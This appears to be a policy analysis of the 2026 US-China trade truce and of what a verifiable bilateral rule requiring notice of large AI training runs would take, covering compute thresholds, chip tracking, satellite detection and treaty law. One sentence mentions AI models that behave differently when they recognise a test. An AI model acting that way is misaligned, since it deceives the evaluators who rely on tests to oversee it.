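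Port fees show how closely the two governments match each other's steps. When China first suspended its fees on American ships in November 2025, it timed the move to match the American suspension, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of special port fees on U.S. ships* (2026). In late October 2026 Washington proposed extending its suspension by two months and allowed four days for public comment, until 30 October, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Proposes Extending Suspension of Port Fees on Chinese-Linked Vessels* (2026). *U.S. Formalizes Two-Month Extension of China Ship Port Fee Suspension* (Schuler, 2026) reports that China announced its own extension on 9 November and the United States formalised its extension at about the same time.

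### What is left for Miami

The truce now expires on 10 January 2027, less than four weeks after the Miami summit. Bessent announced the two-month extension in September. He said the two sides were exploring "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

Trump and Xi have not reached the bigger deal, but they did agree to discuss lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods from each country. China welcomed that agreement, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). They had not completed the cuts by mid-November, and in Shenzhen they did not agree to extend the trade truce again. Greer said afterwards that China must ship more rare earths, and faster, before Washington would consider another extension, according to EconoTimes' *Greer says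 rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026).

The leaders have to decide in Miami whether to extend the truce, and on what terms. China wants the tariff cuts first and the United States wants the rare earths first, so they could agree to do both on the same day, as they did with fentanyl. Another short extension seems likely, because a lapse would hurt both governments and neither has to give up much to avoid it.

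The G20 summit in Miami was meant to suit such a deal. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that Washington had stripped down the G20's agenda. But Trump may have less reason to be generous this time. Analysts told Reuters after Shenzhen that he had gained little from the year's three summits while Xi had strengthened his position, according to the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026).

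### Why some promises held

The promises that held did so partly because they benefited both sides immediately, a breach would have been easy to see, and the other government could have responded quickly. The suspension of the affiliates rule met all three conditions. It helped Chinese companies and their American suppliers from the first day, Washington could not revive the rule without announcing it publicly, and China had its October controls ready to restore.

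China's soybean purchases had a specific target, and the US Agriculture Department publishes sales and shipments every week. In the last full week of October, China took 1.59 million of the 2.53 million tons that the United States shipped (Good 2026, *US Soybean Sales Race Ahead as China Presses for Tariff Cuts*). Rare-earth supplies have no public target and no comparable weekly report. Washington has also been slow to retaliate over the shortfall in rare earths, probably because a new trade war could cut off the supplies that still arrive.

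Everyone could see in 2020 that China was behind on its Phase One purchases, but that alone was not enough to make the deal hold, because the targets were too ambitious and Washington had no convenient penalty.

A simple model shows why slow detection makes a deal fragile. Suppose a deal is worth *c* a month to a government, and secretly breaking it would bring an extra *g* a month until the other side notices after *k* months and ends the deal. Suppose also that the deal has a 3% chance each month of collapsing for an unrelated reason, such as a crisis over Taiwan. The government does better by keeping its word if *c*/*g* is at least (1/0.97)ᵏ − 1, which rises with *k*.

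If a breach is detected after one month, the deal has to be worth only about 3% of the gain from cheating. That figure rises to 44% if detection takes a year and 108% if it takes two. The numbers are illustrative, but a deal that is safe when breaches show up in weekly data can be unsafe when they stay hidden for two years.

### Would promises on AI share these features?

Both governments would benefit from early warnings through the AI incident channel, and a phone line costs almost nothing to maintain. But each alert mainly benefits the country that receives it, while the sender has to admit a failure. A government might therefore keep the channel open for years but fail to report a serious incident.

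Silence would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean that nothing had happened. An intrusion into a foreign network leaves traces that the victim may find later, but an accident inside a company's own laboratory might never become known. A government that retaliated by withholding its own alerts would make both countries less safe. Regular test messages would help a little. Washington and Moscow test their hotline every hour, which shows that the line works but not that either government will use it honestly in a crisis.

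A limit on training AI models would be harder to sustain. Companies would bear the cost at once, while voters and leaders would not see the accidents the limit prevented. Outsiders can spot a large data centre, but they cannot tell from outside what its chips are computing.

Retaliation also works less well against a breach of this kind. If China stops buying soybeans, the United States can restore a tariff, and China can resume its purchases the following season. But a company that secretly trains a more powerful model keeps it after the other side finds out. The illustrative calculation assumes that the gain from cheating ends with the deal, so it overstates how well a training limit would hold. The country that kept its word also could not easily recover the months of development it had lost, and might leave the agreement on suspicion alone.

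However, the leaders might value a training limit far more than any trade deal if they believed it would prevent a catastrophe. In the model, a large enough *c* makes a promise worth keeping even when detection is slow. Neither Trump nor Xi has acted as though the danger were that great, but if a serious accident changed their minds, their record on soybeans and tariffs would be a poor guide to how they would treat an AI agreement.

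### A truce that keeps being renewed

Defenders of deal-making can reply that the truce has lasted longer than many people expected. Negotiators agreed to the first version, which was for 90 days, in Geneva in May 2025. The two governments extended it for another 90 days in August, for a year at Busan, and for two months in 2026. It survived the exchange of export controls in October 2025 and, so far, the American chip restrictions of November 2026. Tariffs have not gone back above 100%.

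Short extensions do not necessarily mean that an arrangement is about to fail. One that both sides keep renewing may be more durable than a permanent one that either side privately wants to leave. The United States and China extended their 1979 science agreement twice, by six months each time, in 2023 and 2024. It then lapsed for more than three months before the two governments renewed it for five years.

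This reply is a good one for tariffs, because each renewal is new evidence that both governments still prefer the truce to a trade war, but it is weaker for AI. The latest renewal lasts about nine weeks, and training Llama 3.1 at Meta's scale would have taken about ten. If a limit on training lasted only that long, a company could gather its chips and data while the limit was in force and start training the day it lapsed.

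## What a binding and checkable AI rule would require

Suppose the United States and China promised each other 30 days' notice before any of their companies began a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, about two and a half times what Llama 3.1 required. Neither government has publicly proposed this. The notice would give the other government time to ask what safety tests the developer planned, but it would not stop any training run. This is close to the least that a binding rule on AI development could require, so a stricter rule would face the same obstacles and others.

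Missile launch notices are a good precedent for a binding AI rule. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. China signed a similar agreement with Russia in 2009. In 2023, when Russia suspended its part in New START, a treaty limiting nuclear arsenals, it said it would keep sending the United States launch notices. The United States and China have therefore both accepted a binding duty to give notice of something militarily sensitive. But satellites detect a missile launch almost at once, so inspectors aren't needed to catch an unannounced one, whereas an AI training run gives no such signal.

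### From a leaders' statement to a draft

Trump and Xi would probably begin with a sentence in a joint statement. They could draft the details in their existing AI dialogue and send the notices through the incident channel once it works. In mid-November, Bessent gave no start date for the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

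They have no agreement to share information before something goes wrong. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, written for Caixin, Abiri (2026) calls the incident channel a good first step but points out that it operates only after a problem occurs. He wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system, and thinks an idea that has become American policy stands in the way. A notice of training would come even earlier, before the model exists.

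Most specialists would start with something looser than a binding rule. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing first need to get used to talking regularly. In October, according to China Daily, Matt Sheehan proposed technical exchanges on problems such as how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. These exchanges would show officials what the other side can realistically disclose. They could also continue for years without producing a binding obligation, because each government would get useful information without accepting one.

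### Setting the threshold

Developers can estimate a run's computing needs in advance from the number of parameters and tokens, so they would know whether it would cross the threshold. But a company could split one run into two to stay under it, starting the second from the saved result of the first, so the rule should count all the computing that went into a model. It should probably also count later training that improves a finished base model. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concentrate on the initial training but expect that governments may later have to cover these other stages.

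There is no consensus on where to set a computing threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set such thresholds. Those four would ban training at levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10²⁶ for reporting, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models that may pose systemic risks. China's main AI rules do not use a computing threshold.

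The choice of threshold also determines who has to report. By most estimates, the largest American training runs had passed 10²⁶ operations by 2025. The main training run for DeepSeek-V3, the base of the Chinese model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, took only about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Chinese runs are probably larger now, but American companies might still file most of the notices under a threshold of 10²⁶. Washington would want a lower threshold to cover more Chinese models, which would be harder to check.

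A high threshold keeps the list of companies short. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* presents this as the reason to act soon. It argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google account for most American frontier training, so a rule written now could hold, whereas late controls on a whole manufacturing sector could not. This argument fits the United States better than China, where several companies compete near the front and the leaders change often.

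### What developers would report

A useful notice could be short, listing the developer's name, the data centre, the planned start date, the expected amount of computing, and the dangerous abilities the developer intends to test for. It would not need to include the model's design or training data, which are the main commercial secrets.

Each government would first have to collect this information from its own companies. Biden's order required American companies to report similar information about training above 10²⁶ operations, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Under a June 2026 order, evaluations of advanced models are voluntary, according to the Asia Society. American companies that sell in Europe have some practice with reporting, because the EU requires them to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass its threshold.

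In China, developers must file public generative AI services with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment before launch, but a company can train a model for internal use without filing. No rule requires companies to report training runs, though Beijing already supervises the companies closely and could quickly impose one.

### Counting the chips

To check the notices, inspectors would need to know where the chips were and how they were being used. The simplest method is to visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments allowed physical access.

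Inspectors could also follow new chips from the factory, because a few companies dominate production. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible to track every new AI chip through this supply chain to a monitored site. But China makes some AI chips at home, so inspectors would need access to its factories too.

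Another proposal is to give each chip a physical identifier and record it in an international registry. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) warns that such hardware methods need more research and might require owners to modify or retire chips already in use.

### Finding undeclared data centres

A count of declared chips is of little use if a company also has an undeclared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it could attribute 1.12 million to China but not to particular owners. Knowing a chip's owner does not reveal its location, and Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only about 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

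Satellites help detect large AI data centres because the chips produce so much heat. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. A thousand H100s can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and a hundred fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

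Whether that is good enough depends on the threshold. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to complete a run, assuming each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice.

| Size of run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | 8 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |
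| 10²⁷ operations | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take most of a year or longer at a site small enough to avoid detection by satellite, and in that time an employee might reveal it or a competitor might overtake the model. A site with a few thousand chips could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in a few months. Either country could therefore cheat more easily under a 10²⁵ threshold, although it would cover more Chinese developers.

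A determined government could do better than the table suggests. Ten hidden sites with 5,000 H100s each could together finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months, plus some time to send data between them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes the growing success of such decentralised training as a challenge for inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten also cannot rule out that a government using active concealment could hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips at a single site.

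The threshold would also have to fall over time to keep covering dangerous models, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, negotiators would have to cut a threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ in a little over two years. The agreement would become harder to check as the threshold fell.

Inspectors would use satellites mainly to decide where to look. Baker and colleagues suggest combining them with visits to suspect sites and a practice from nuclear inspections, in which inspectors compare a building with its plans to check for hidden rooms.

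### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors at a declared data centre would also have to distinguish a large training run from ordinary use, such as answering customers' questions. In training, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange updates to its parameters. A model answering questions usually runs on a much smaller group of chips, and little data passes between groups. Devices attached to the network cables and power supply could in principle detect the difference without reading any of the data.

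Training records offer a second check. A developer could save copies of the model at intervals during training and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, which would expose any later alteration. Inspectors would pick a short stretch of training at random, rerun it and see whether it led from one saved copy to the next. This could show that a declared run was what the developer claimed, but not that other chips were idle.

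*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes that where these methods fail, operators would have to switch off the chips and inspectors would verify that they stayed off. That might suit the paper's draft treaty, which bans large training runs, but it would be far too drastic a way to enforce a duty to send a notice.

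| Method | How ready it is | What the inspected side would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Could start once governments allow access | The location, number and type of its chips |
| Satellite images | In use; mostly reliable for large, unconcealed sites | Nothing that it could easily keep secret |
| Visits to suspect sites | Familiar from arms control, but new to AI | The inside of buildings that may hold unrelated secrets |
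| Network and power measurements | Proposed, with important details unfinished | When it trains models, and roughly how large they are |
| Rerunning part of the training | Proposed, with important details unfinished | Its model, code and data, at least to the computer that does the check |

Helpfully, the methods that governments could use soonest reveal the least about AI models themselves. Governments might base a first agreement on chip counts, satellites and a few visits a year, and accept that they would miss some violations. Imperfect checks may be enough for a rule that requires notice of training runs, because a government gains little by hiding a run it is allowed to carry out. It would gain far more by cheating on a ban.

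Even chip counts would be awkward. Chinese companies have some smuggled Nvidia chips, and declaring them would give American prosecutors evidence. Beijing would want Washington to promise not to use declarations to enforce export controls, a promise no administration could easily defend in Congress. American companies have many more data centres to open to inspectors, and some of those companies also work for the Pentagon. These problems would arise when the two governments checked each other's enforcement, which Koopmanschap and Barten did not examine.

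### Treaty or executive agreement

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the US senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote, so 34 senators can block one. Neither party comes close to holding 67 seats, so a treaty needs votes from both. New START passed by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, more than eight months after the US and Russian presidents signed it. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, by 51 votes to 48. China signed the same treaty and has not ratified it either.

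An executive agreement, such as the 1988 agreement on missile launches, can take effect when the two sides sign it. An American law prevents presidents from limiting the country's armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. A duty to give notice would not limit armaments, so Trump could probably accept it on his own authority.

Making companies comply is harder. An international agreement signed by the president alone does not normally give him new powers over private firms, so he would need an existing law. Biden based his reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, and critics argued that he stretched it. The courts have rejected Trump's use of emergency powers to impose tariffs. Congress could remove the doubt by passing an ordinary law, which needs a majority in each house, although in practice most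 bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

Executive agreements are easy to leave. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote. Trump took the United States out, Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. A future president could end an AI agreement in the same way.

A Senate vote would offer only limited protection against withdrawal. Trump withdrew the United States from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 without asking the Senate, which had approved it in 1988. Ratification helps mainly because a treaty is more embarrassing to abandon when many senators from both parties have supported it. A long withdrawal period might matter more. If a departing country had to keep sending notices for six months, it could not secretly start its largest training run a week after withdrawing without breaking the agreement.

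In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties, and the party leadership controls the outcome. Xi could get a treaty approved much faster than Trump and also reverse himself with less public resistance.

### Trump's position on guardrails

Trump's statements in autumn 2026 make it hard to know what AI rules he would accept. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In early October he created an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A month later he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). He then told foreign leaders in Shenzhen that his government opposed robust regulation.

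These remarks conflict less than they seem to. Trump has moved from dismissing the danger to accepting light measures, but he has consistently opposed anything he thinks would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed with AI companies on 29 September, fits this pattern. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

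The accord could help with a notice rule, because an auditor who already examines a company's controls could also confirm that it had reported its large training runs. Washington could then pass the result to Beijing without letting Chinese officials inside the company. But the accord's commitments are voluntary. If a company stopped complying, the United States would still owe China the notice and might have no legal way to get the information.

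Public opinion would probably not stop Trump from making an AI agreement with China. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found 73% somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Neither result shows that voters want an agreement with China, or that they would punish a senator for opposing one.

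Some companies might welcome a mutual rule. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also said his company was holding back, according to ABC News. Amodei warned at the same time that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Advance notice from China would help American companies judge whether a Chinese rival was about to attempt something much larger, though it would not remove Amodei's worry.

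A government that opposes strong regulation at home could accept a mutual rule with China more easily than a domestic one, because the mutual rule would also bind American companies' Chinese competitors. Trump's condition for guardrails is that they not put the United States behind, which is a reason to negotiate them with China. His interest in verifying the ban on biological weapons also suggests that he does not object to every form of international checking.

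An international promise about private companies eventually has to become a domestic requirement. Trump would be asking American developers for information that he stopped requiring them to give Washington, and Washington would then pass it to Beijing. He might do this for a short notice that costs companies almost nothing. A limit on training would require him to impose the kind of domestic regulation he says he opposes, even if the limit were part of a deal with Xi.

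### China's rules and its wish to catch up

Beijing regulates AI more than Washington does, so it has no general objection to telling AI companies what to do, but it also wants them to grow quickly. In the DigiChina collection, Lizzi Lee describes a tension between firmer rules and faster innovation, especially with AI agents, which Beijing sees as a chance to leap ahead. A notice rule would not force Beijing to choose between the two, since companies could still train whatever they liked.

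Beijing would worry more than Washington about losing secrecy. A notice of a very large run would show Washington that a Chinese company had enough chips to attempt it, and American officials might respond by tightening export controls. A series of small runs would be just as revealing, because it would suggest that the controls were working. The United States would also reveal its plans, but it has no comparable reason to fear that China will cut off its chips.

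China might therefore ask for something in return, such as a pause in new chip restrictions while the agreement lasts. Most American analysts who favour AI talks would reject that trade. A rule that leaves both countries free to train AI models could still become part of the chip dispute.

### Responding to a breach

Some breaches would be innocent. A training run might grow past the threshold after a promising start, or a company might fail to tell its own government. The agreement would need a way to distinguish these cases from deliberate cheating. One side could send a question through the incident channel, set a deadline for an answer, and then perhaps request a visit. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a standing commission in 1972 to privately discuss complaints about their arms agreements. The US–China AI dialogue has no such published procedure.

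The penalties the two governments use most, tariffs and export controls, are too severe for a late notice, and using them would put the trade truce at risk. A better first step would be to require each government to fine its own offending company and report that it had done so. This depends on neither leader stepping in to soften the penalty, as Trump did for ZTE.

Serious disputes could last for years. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2014, Russia denied the charge throughout, and the United States did not withdraw until 2019. A disputed AI model could become obsolete in that time, so a complaint procedure would have to produce an answer within weeks.

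### What forecasters expect

In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, gave a 9% chance that the US and China would reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029. A notice rule would probably not count as such an agreement, since it does not limit development, and it should be easier to achieve.

Forecasters gave higher odds on an older Metaculus question with a longer time frame. In July 2025, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) showed a 19% chance by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040. The question covers treaties that control or monitor AI development, so a treaty requiring advance notice might qualify. The lower figure in 2026 does not show that forecasters had become more pessimistic, because the two questions differ too much.

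The prediction market Manifold has a question closer to the work of the AI dialogue. *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* covers whether the official talks will produce a joint commitment to a shared technical safety benchmark or evaluation framework by 31 December 2027. The probability stood at 25% in May 2026, but apparently nobody had traded on the question, so the figure means very little. Another small Manifold market gave a 23% chance in March 2026 of an international moratorium on the most advanced AI by the end of 2033. The moratorium would have to be binding or enforced, though coordinated national policies could count without a treaty.

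All these figures date from before the Washington summit. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published ten days before the summit, also advised readers not to rule the two leaders out. The dialogue and incident channel that followed the summit are a reason to somewhat raise the odds of a notice rule, because they give officials a place to negotiate one and a possible way to deliver the notices. They are a much weaker reason to raise the odds of a limit, since neither leader has offered to restrict his own country's developers.
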